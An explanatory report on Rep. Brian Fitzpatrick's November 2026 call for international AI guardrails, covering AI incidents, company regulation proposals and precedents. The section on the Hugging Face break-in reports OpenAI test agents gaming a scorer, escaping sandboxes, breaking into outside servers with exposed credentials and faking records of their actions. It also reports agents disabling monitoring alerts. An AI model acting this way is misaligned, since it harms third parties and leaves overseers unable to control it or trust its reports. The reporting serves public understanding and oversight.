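# Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick's November 2026 warning about AI without international guardrails

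## What did Fitzpatrick say, and who is he?

On Sunday 29 November 2026, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Pennsylvania, called for international guardrails on artificial intelligence (AI). He was speaking on "Face the Nation", a CBS political interview programme. In this debate, guardrails are rules or technical safeguards, whether legally binding or voluntary, that limit how people build or use AI. Examples include a law that makes companies test a system before releasing it and software that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

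Nancy Cordes stood in for the programme's usual presenter, Margaret Brennan, that morning, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Nov. 29, 2026* (2026). Fitzpatrick joined from Cumberland, Maine. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of the interview, Cordes begins with the week's main story, Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Fitzpatrick asks for "transparency and disclosure" about it.

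"There absolutely has to be guardrails," Fitzpatrick said of AI, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026). "If not, we're going to end up in a very, very dangerous place," he said, referring to danger "not just in America but in the world". A caption for CBS's video of the interview, which the congressional news site VoteWiser reposted as *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick predicts "very, very dangerous place" without international AI guardrails*, has "going to be in" instead of "going to end up in", but the meaning is much the same. Both versions make a conditional prediction without giving a date or specifying the harm.

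### The argument in parts

The rest of his case comes from WRAK's *Fitzpatrick Calls For Global AI Guardrails* (2026), a summary that the radio station in Williamsport, Pennsylvania, published the next day. The summary calls for some caution because the station tags it as AI-assisted, credits its main quotation to another website instead of the broadcast, and mostly paraphrases Fitzpatrick. It does make clear that he was warning about security threats that reach beyond America's borders, rather than dangers such as lost jobs.

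Fitzpatrick argued that one country's restrictions would not be enough, and he compared the problem to climate change. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so a country that cuts its own emissions still suffers from everyone else's. If the same is true of AI, Americans could still be exposed to a system built or run abroad, despite strict rules at home.

He also made an argument about competition. According to WRAK, he said that companies that accept restrictions fall behind companies that do not, and that international standards would remove that disadvantage. This argument is about the disadvantage of going first, while his climate argument is about the spread of harm. It supports international rules only if some of the competition is foreign, because Congress could restrict all the American companies itself.

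Fitzpatrick then said the companies themselves were asking the government to regulate them. "You've never had that in the history of our country," he said, and he extended the claim to the history of the world. Taken literally, this is wrong, since Mark Zuckerberg, for one, publicly asked governments for new internet rules in 2019, when he ran Facebook. Fitzpatrick said the companies were asking because "they know that guardrails are needed". A company may ask for rules because it fears its own product, but it may also have commercial reasons.

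WRAK then cites as examples executives at Anthropic and OpenAI who have called for restrictions on the pace of AI development, and a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the arrival of superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is unclear whether Fitzpatrick gave these examples or the article added them. Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, which means they train frontier models, those among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next, which makes it hard to write rules based on the term.

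Fitzpatrick said China has to be part of the discussion because uncontrolled AI could affect every country. That reason would apply just as well to Brazil or Nigeria. The competition argument gives a more specific reason to single out China, since American companies would worry most about losing ground to strong foreign rivals.

His only concrete evidence was what WRAK describes as an alleged cyberattack by independent automated "bots", which he cited as an example of systems operating without direct human involvement. The description fits the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents. "Bot" is a loose word for such systems, since it also covers simple programs that post spam or repeat a fixed script. An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal set by a person, using tools such as a browser or a command line and deciding most of the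 steps itself.

Finally, he wanted Congress to step in and work towards a global solution, as CBS News put it. The caption that VoteWiser reposted contrasts this call with President Donald Trump's resistance to guardrails. WRAK adds that Trump had recently indicated support for joint safeguards with China, without details.

### A departing congressman

Fitzpatrick worked as an FBI agent before entering politics. He won his first House election in 2016 and represents Bucks County, in the suburbs north of Philadelphia. He sits on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies and whose members see classified material. That background may explain why he treats AI as a security problem, but it doesn't settle whether he is right. Public evidence can test most of the claims in the interview.

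He also co-chairs the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of House Democrats and Republicans that looks for measures both parties can support. His Democratic co-chair is Tom Suozzi of New York.

He lost his seat in the November 2026 election and his term ends in January 2027, so he had about five weeks left in office when he urged Congress to act. Any law or agreement that follows will need other sponsors.

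A week after the interview, Fitzpatrick returned to the programme with three other Republicans: Michael McCaul of Texas, Don Bacon of Nebraska and Mike Turner of Ohio. They recorded the conversation on 3 December and CBS broadcast part of it on 6 December, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of the group interview. AI was prominent in that day's programme, which Brennan opened by speaking of an "explosion of concern over artificial intelligence", according to the broadcast transcript that Christopher (2026) reposted in *Face The Nation 12-06-2026*. But she introduced the four as foreign policy voices about to leave Congress, and said they would discuss Ukraine, the isolationist wing of their party "and a lot more".

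### What guardrails might he want?

In his reported remarks Fitzpatrick did not define the word. The nearest thing to a specification is a letter that he and Suozzi sent to Trump on 24 September 2026, together with the caucus's working group on AI, as the president was meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. It predates his defeat, so the call for international rules was not something he took up only once he had no more elections to fight. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) announced the letter with a short summary of its requests:

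- American leadership of international efforts to set clear standards for the safe and secure development of advanced AI.
- Stronger coordination on AI safety between the United States and China, including testing.
- Incident reporting as part of that coordination. The term means a duty or promise to tell a government, or another country, when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.
- Clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity aimed at American critical infrastructure, a category that includes power grids and water systems.

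Much of this matches the interview, including the points about international standards and China's involvement. The members also said that the country could protect its security, strengthen its technological lead and set the rules at the same time. That contradicts the usual objection that safety rules would make America lose its lead, but the members asserted it without supporting it.

The requests leave unclear what "testing" would involve. Each government could test its own country's models against a common standard, the two could exchange results, or each could let the other's experts examine its models, which would be far more intrusive. It is also unclear from the summary whether the standards would be binding, meaning that the parties would have a legal duty to follow them, as with a statute or a treaty in force. Governments can also "coordinate" through declarations or voluntary commitments,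 which create no such duty.

None of the requests in the summary would slow AI development. It includes no pause, no limit on the size or ability of models, and no licence requirement for training them. If the letter reflects what Fitzpatrick wants, he is asking for less than the restrictions on pace that WRAK attributes to executives at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The request about cyber activity also fits poorly with the attack he mentioned on television. Threatening consequences can deter a foreign government or a criminal gang from using AI to break into a power company. But when AI agents carry out an attack that nobody ordered, the threat has to apply to someone else, presumably the company that built or was running them, which may well be American.

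## What evidence is there that AI is already dangerous across borders?

The evidence linking Fitzpatrick's "bots" to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is circumstantial, because the radio summary of his remarks, which the Harrisburg station WHP 580 also published, does not name the attack. "Face the Nation" had interviewed Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 2 August, when Brennan said that an "autonomous AI cyber actor" had attacked his company, according to CBS News' transcript. California sued OpenAI over the break-in thirteen days before Fitzpatrick spoke, which would explain the word "alleged". Fitzpatrick's state, Pennsylvania, also belongs to a coalition of 15 that has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Fitzpatrick may have meant another incident, since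 Brennan spoke in August of "a series of alarming hacking incidents", but the Hugging Face break-in has the most public evidence behind it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", to prove they succeeded. The company did not intend to attack anyone. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to keep it away from other systems.

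*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

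Some of the tasks were impossible because the practice software had no usable weakness. On 8 July, agents with such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Within hours they could produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

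That search led the agents to Hugging Face as a possible source of records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers and began moving through its systems. About 700 agents took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began quickly joined it. Activity dropped on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

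OpenAI first said that the hundreds of agents that broke into a real company were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. They were looking for information about a safeguard that they feared but had only read about, and that OpenAI had never implemented.

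The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group's research and because they tended to help their "peers". The investigators report no sign that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. This makes the episode less sinister than a machine revolt, but an intruder with a trivial motive can still do serious damage.

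Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained faked command results. All the fakes the investigators saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, skilful fakes would be harder to find, and the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

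Several limits affect how far the investigation can be relied on. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential material before publication. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on those models, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous records. They acknowledged that, when editing, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from giving outsiders access. They did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how much harm the attack did, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

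OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company said its AI had escaped from the sandbox, used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

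On 26 August OpenAI published its own technical report alongside the independent one, as SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) noted. The company had already disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. It also disclosed that they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

### Other incidents, and California's lawsuit

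Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder, which cites METR. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. An agent that leaves its sandbox but stays inside its developer's network has broken a rule without harming an outsider. In July, however, the agents did reach outsiders, including Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues mention that the agents also gained access to a computing environment that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal.

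California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. The Associated Press reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

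Bonta also called it "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The number is hard to interpret without a definition of an incident, since it could include anything from a cheated test to a break-in. The complaint also includes a more specific item, OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

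No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive effort to understand and fix such behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may or may not work as a defence against one state's lawsuit, but it supports Fitzpatrick's warning, because correcting one lab in court won't fix a problem common to all the major ones.

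### Misuse by people

AI could endanger people in other countries through failures such as July's, but people can also use it deliberately to do harm. The evidence of deliberate harm is clearest in software security. On 17 November two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, wrote to the director of national intelligence that AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws faster than many organisations can respond. They added that installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months. They cited recent problems, including obscure bugs that AI had uncovered and AI-powered intrusions in Japan, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026).

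The number of known software flaws was rising before the most capable of these models appeared. The CVE list, which catalogues them publicly, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, up from about 29,000 in 2023, so a rising count does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

Not every flaw that an AI finds is soon used in an attack. Attackers never exploit most of the flaws on record, and many of the people searching are defenders. When a defender finds and reports a flaw, users can usually patch it eventually. But the number of flaws is a poor measure of harm, because one flaw in a program that every hospital uses can matter more than a thousand in programs that hardly anyone runs.

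Harm of this kind crosses borders easily because companies and governments around the world run much of the same software. A criminal in one country can use a flaw against victims in many others, often beyond the reach of the victims' police. But when a company fixes a widely used program, customers everywhere can install the fix, even without an agreement between their governments.

Biological weapons are the graver form of misuse, but warnings about them are mostly forecasts. A speaker at a congressional hearing warned that, without the right safeguards, the models that find software flaws could also help someone through the hardest steps of making such a weapon, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. If the weapon spread an infectious disease, borders would not contain it for long. This danger best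 fits Fitzpatrick's comparison with climate change, because one country's weak safeguards could expose all the others.

### Loss of control

Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. By that standard, the July break-in was a partial and temporary case. OpenAI did not control what its agents were doing and for a time did not know about it, but Hugging Face could still lock them out, and most of the agents stopped when their runs ended.

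In February 2026, a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the second *International AI Safety Report*, with the backing of about 30 governments. The report treated full loss of control as a future risk. It judged that AI systems then lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously, and it noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is. The break-in five months later adds evidence on two points that forecasts of loss of control depend on. Large numbers of agents coordinated without permission, and together they achieved things that the investigators judged a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

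The July break-in is a poor example of cross-border harm in the legal sense, because American law applies to both companies. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Hugging Face, though founded by French entrepreneurs, has its headquarters in New York. Technically, however, nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents would have behaved differently if the servers had belonged to a company in Paris or Seoul. They went where they expected to find useful information. The break-in therefore shows that an AI agent can harm an organisation that has no dealings with the test the agent is taking part in. It is a small inference that an agent could do the same abroad, but the break-in did not demonstrate it.

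### Conflict between states

Governments may also use AI against one another. The speaker at the House hearing asked listeners to imagine a Chinese state hacker, "the kind already" inside American power and water systems, with a model that finds unknown flaws faster than any human team. American officials have said for years that Chinese hackers have entered such systems, and the hackers didn't need AI of this kind to do it. Their use of such a model is a forecast, and it would add speed and scale to what they can already do. According to the same speaker, the developer of the most advanced of these models judged it too dangerous for public release and shared it with about 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws before adversaries found them.

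Danger between states crosses borders by definition, but the kind of guardrails Fitzpatrick's September letter requested would only partly address it. Common testing standards can stop a company from releasing an unsafe product, but they would do much less to stop a government from secretly building a cyberweapon.

An AI accident could also be mistaken for an attack by another government. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the United States had attacked them. No such case is known, but the possibility gives the two governments a concrete reason to warn each other about accidents, even if they can agree on nothing else.

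### How large is the risk?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed sceptical argument. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk. They argue that a system will have to prove itself reliable in less important work before a company trusts it with important decisions, and that familiar methods such as monitoring and restricted access can keep it in check. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from failures, than into limiting who can have powerful AI.

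The break-in came fifteen months after the essay appeared and offers some support to both sides. Much of what went wrong would be familiar to any security engineer: exposed credentials, a shared system that did not keep its users apart, and a developer that failed to notice. Hugging Face's own defenders caught the intruders, as the case for resilience would predict. But the agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. The argument that people will hand over power gradually depends on people knowing what their systems can reach, and OpenAI did not know this for several days in July.

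Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback, sees far more danger. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one of his worries, that training rewards models for scoring well on whatever people can measure, whether or not that is what people want. The hundreds of agents that attacked a company to find out how their test was scored are a clear example of this.

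The illustration falls short of a takeover, however. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer in the period the investigators studied, and the investigators saw no plan that reached beyond the test. For a takeover to follow, more capable models would have to keep the habit of gaming their tasks, gaming would have to lead them to seize resources or resist correction, and defenders would have to fail to stop them in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would most doubt that defenders would fail. The July evidence suggests that agents have the habit and shows them seizing some resources, but it gives little indication of how defenders would fare against stronger systems. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

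Sceptics in Washington often question the motives behind AI warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported in September that Republicans in Congress were dismissing the industry's warnings as a money grab. The same month, President Trump rejected calls for more oversight after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown and warned of an existential threat, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). It is reasonable to discount a forecast from someone who might profit from it, but there is less reason to discount the break-in, because a victim detected it, outside investigators examined it, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to wish it had never happened.

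### What the incidents imply for rules

The case for some rules is strong even if the risk is modest. OpenAI decided when outsiders got access, what they could examine and what they could publish. The Decoder reported that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A legal duty to do so would not depend on a company's goodwill. Better monitoring during tests and a duty to warn possible victims quickly would also have helped. California's lawsuit may produce some of these changes, but it came four months after the attack, and suing over past harm is a slow way to set standards when the technology is changing quickly.

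Congress or a state could impose all of those measures on the companies within its reach without a treaty. The developer and the main victim were both American, so the July break-in is better evidence for domestic rules than for the international ones Fitzpatrick wants.

The case for international guardrails depends on how AI agents behave at developers outside the reach of American law. If agents from every major lab misbehave in tests, as OpenAI's spokesman implied, then those from Chinese labs presumably do too, and an agent running in Shanghai could one day break into a computer system in Philadelphia. An American attorney general could do little about it, and unless the two countries had some form of incident reporting, Americans might not learn of the problem until the break-in had happened.

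## Are AI companies really asking to be regulated?

Several AI companies are asking to be regulated, but they are asking for different things. A company can ask for a law, which would bind it even if it later changed its mind. It can also propose an agreement with its competitors, or make a voluntary promise and invite them to copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI did all three in 2026. Both mostly want any slowdown to include their rivals.

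### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in mid-September, giving two reasons for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). First, since about the summer, AI has become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. He fears that this could advance faster than people can understand and control the results. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face makes him worry that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

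Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects the calls for a pause that began in 2023, because models at that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

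Anthropic committed to one part of the plan without waiting for anyone else. It promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so they can report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way. The evaluators will come from several organisations and see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

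This promise applies even if no rival matches it, though no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. The slowdown, however, is conditional. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. In June, Anthropic said that slowing down without coordination could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

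Anthropic also asks for laws, and its requests became stricter during the year. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, proposed that frontier developers test their models, publish summaries of the results and regularly bring in independent evaluators. Some of that would add little to Anthropic's obligations, since California and New York already had laws requiring part of the disclosure. But Amodei also wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted a federal agency with the power to block a model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

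By November, Amodei was outlining legislation that would also regulate the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also set "speed limits" so that AI could not take over its own improvement entirely, and it would control the pace of frontier development. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

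### OpenAI, and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. They published the idea the day after Fitzpatrick's interview, so he cannot have had it in mind, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a version the week before. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but society must make deliberate choices before superintelligence arrives.

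Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring models by how well they predict text. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

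This is a proposal for an industry agreement, but one sentence in it sounds unconditional. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Taken literally, that binds OpenAI whatever its rivals do, but without a first limit it would be hard to show that the company had broken its word. Altman and Brockman also argue that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, which is the same competition argument Fitzpatrick made.

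OpenAI has slowed down alone at least once. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox.

OpenAI has asked for law in other documents. On 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that included "reverse federalism", its term for Congress writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In July Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The forum would use access to markets and to frontier models, including OpenAI's own, as leverage over those that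 did not comply.

Anthropic answered the November proposal on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, and he published Anthropic's own figures, which labs rarely do. He also saw three drawbacks in using OpenAI's measure as the basis for a limit. His main concern was to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The two companies therefore agreed that some common measure would be useful, but they had not settled on what to measure or what number to set. Offering to work on a measure also does not commit a company to accepting a limit.

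### The rest of the industry

Alexandr Wang's remarks are a weak example of a company asking for rules. WRAK gives no details of the Meta executive's warning about superintelligence. Axios reported in November that, in a public argument over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, Wang had supported keeping humans in charge. As reported, Wang did not ask for a law, an industry agreement or voluntary testing in either remark, so neither binds Meta to anything. In July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had taken a different position from Amodei's. He argued that broad public access to "personal superintelligence" would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

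Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for something between binding law and voluntary commitments. His model is FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI version would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Amodei's agency would have power over releases from the start.

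The companies have agreed most easily on voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six of them signed an accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the signatories. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

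Some of the pressure comes from employees. In July, more than 1,100 frontier lab employees signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, but that the companies wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party. By September, Pachocki was writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

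### Has it never happened before?

Examples of large companies asking for regulation go back more than a century, but Senator Dick Durbin found the AI companies' requests extraordinary before Fitzpatrick did. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license powerful AI models, and Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before.

Theodore Vail, who ran AT&T from 1907 to 1919, told shareholders that he had no serious objection to public control if it was independent and fair. AT&T's original patents had expired in the 1890s, and independent companies operated close to half of the country's telephones when he took over. Vail argued that the telephone worked best as one national system, and he offered regulation as the public's protection against a monopoly. Congress put telephone companies under a federal commission in 1910. Three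 years later AT&T settled an antitrust dispute by agreeing to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines and to limit its purchases of competitors. A 1921 law made such purchases easier again. AT&T gave up some control over its prices and in return got a monopoly that the government tolerated until the 1980s.

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, supported federal regulation of tobacco for most of the 2000s. In 2009, Congress passed a law that put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration. Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, so the law's restrictions on advertising and new products made it harder for smaller brands to catch up, and competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law also stopped the agency from banning cigarettes outright. But the company's interest in the law did not make it a bad one. Leading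 anti-smoking groups supported it too, because it restricted marketing to children and gave a regulator power over what went into cigarettes.

In 2018, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move personal data between services. Congress passed no general law on any of these subjects, so Facebook gained whatever goodwill the appeal earned without having to comply with one. By January 2025, Zuckerberg was promising to work with Trump against foreign governments that, in his view, were going after American companies.

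The chemical company DuPont came closest to what Fitzpatrick described, because it wanted international rules. In 1986 it supported worldwide limits on CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer, although it was their largest producer. It did not want American rules that left foreign competitors free to keep selling them, and it was well placed to sell substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in 1987.

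So Fitzpatrick's claim about "the history of the world" is wrong, but his surprise is reasonable, because the AI companies' position is unusual. Vail, Philip Morris and Zuckerberg did not ask for help in slowing the improvement of their own best products, or warn that those products might escape human control.

### Do they want to write their own rules?

The precedents suggest that a company can sincerely want regulation and also profit from it. The danger is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed by the Associated Press in September thought Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety measures, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

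The second part of that has some support. OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic invited the evaluators who work there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He adds that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

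The timing of the warnings has also made people suspicious. Within two weeks around the start of June, OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings about the speed of AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. But that doesn't explain requests for a regulator who could block the product, because most investors wouldn't welcome one.

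The charge of regulatory capture is strongest for rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say closer scrutiny of such models could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, so rules that kept open ones off the market would remove cheap competition. Amodei replies that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it, update its safeguards or prevent misuse. He is technically correct, but the rules would still help his company. OpenAI told Axios that it sees open source as part of "democratizing access".

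The critics' case is harder to make for testing requirements. Such requirements favour companies that already have lawyers and security teams, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do. But Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all aim their proposals at the small class of frontier models, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would mostly avoid the requirements. The burden would fall on new companies trying to reach the frontier.

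A shared limit on capability could even hurt the companies proposing it. If the leading lab has to stop at some threshold while it proves that its safeguards work, the labs behind it can keep improving until they reach the same threshold. The leader would lose some of its advantage unless the rules also stopped the other labs where they were. Amodei thinks, perhaps optimistically, that coordination would give developers time without reducing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

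The companies also have an innocent reason to ask for government help instead of agreeing among themselves, because competitors who jointly hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has argued that this legal uncertainty discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. It quotes a market-leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A government that allowed companies to coordinate would also need to make sure they did not use that permission to fix prices.

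Some critics think Anthropic has asked for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised Amodei's earlier plan for transparency laws first and binding rules later. He expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, but California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law. His later requests for mandatory testing and speed limits partly address that objection.

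### Where the money goes

Political spending is only a rough guide to which rules companies want enough to pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for, so the companies' positions on particular bills are more useful.

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic endorsed California's narrower law, SB 53. In 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency, but in May 2025 he told another that requiring government approval before the release of powerful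 models would be disastrous.

The companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides in elections. Brockman is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums for campaign advertising. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from him, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. It supports one national framework instead of separate state laws, and has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into groups active in state elections.

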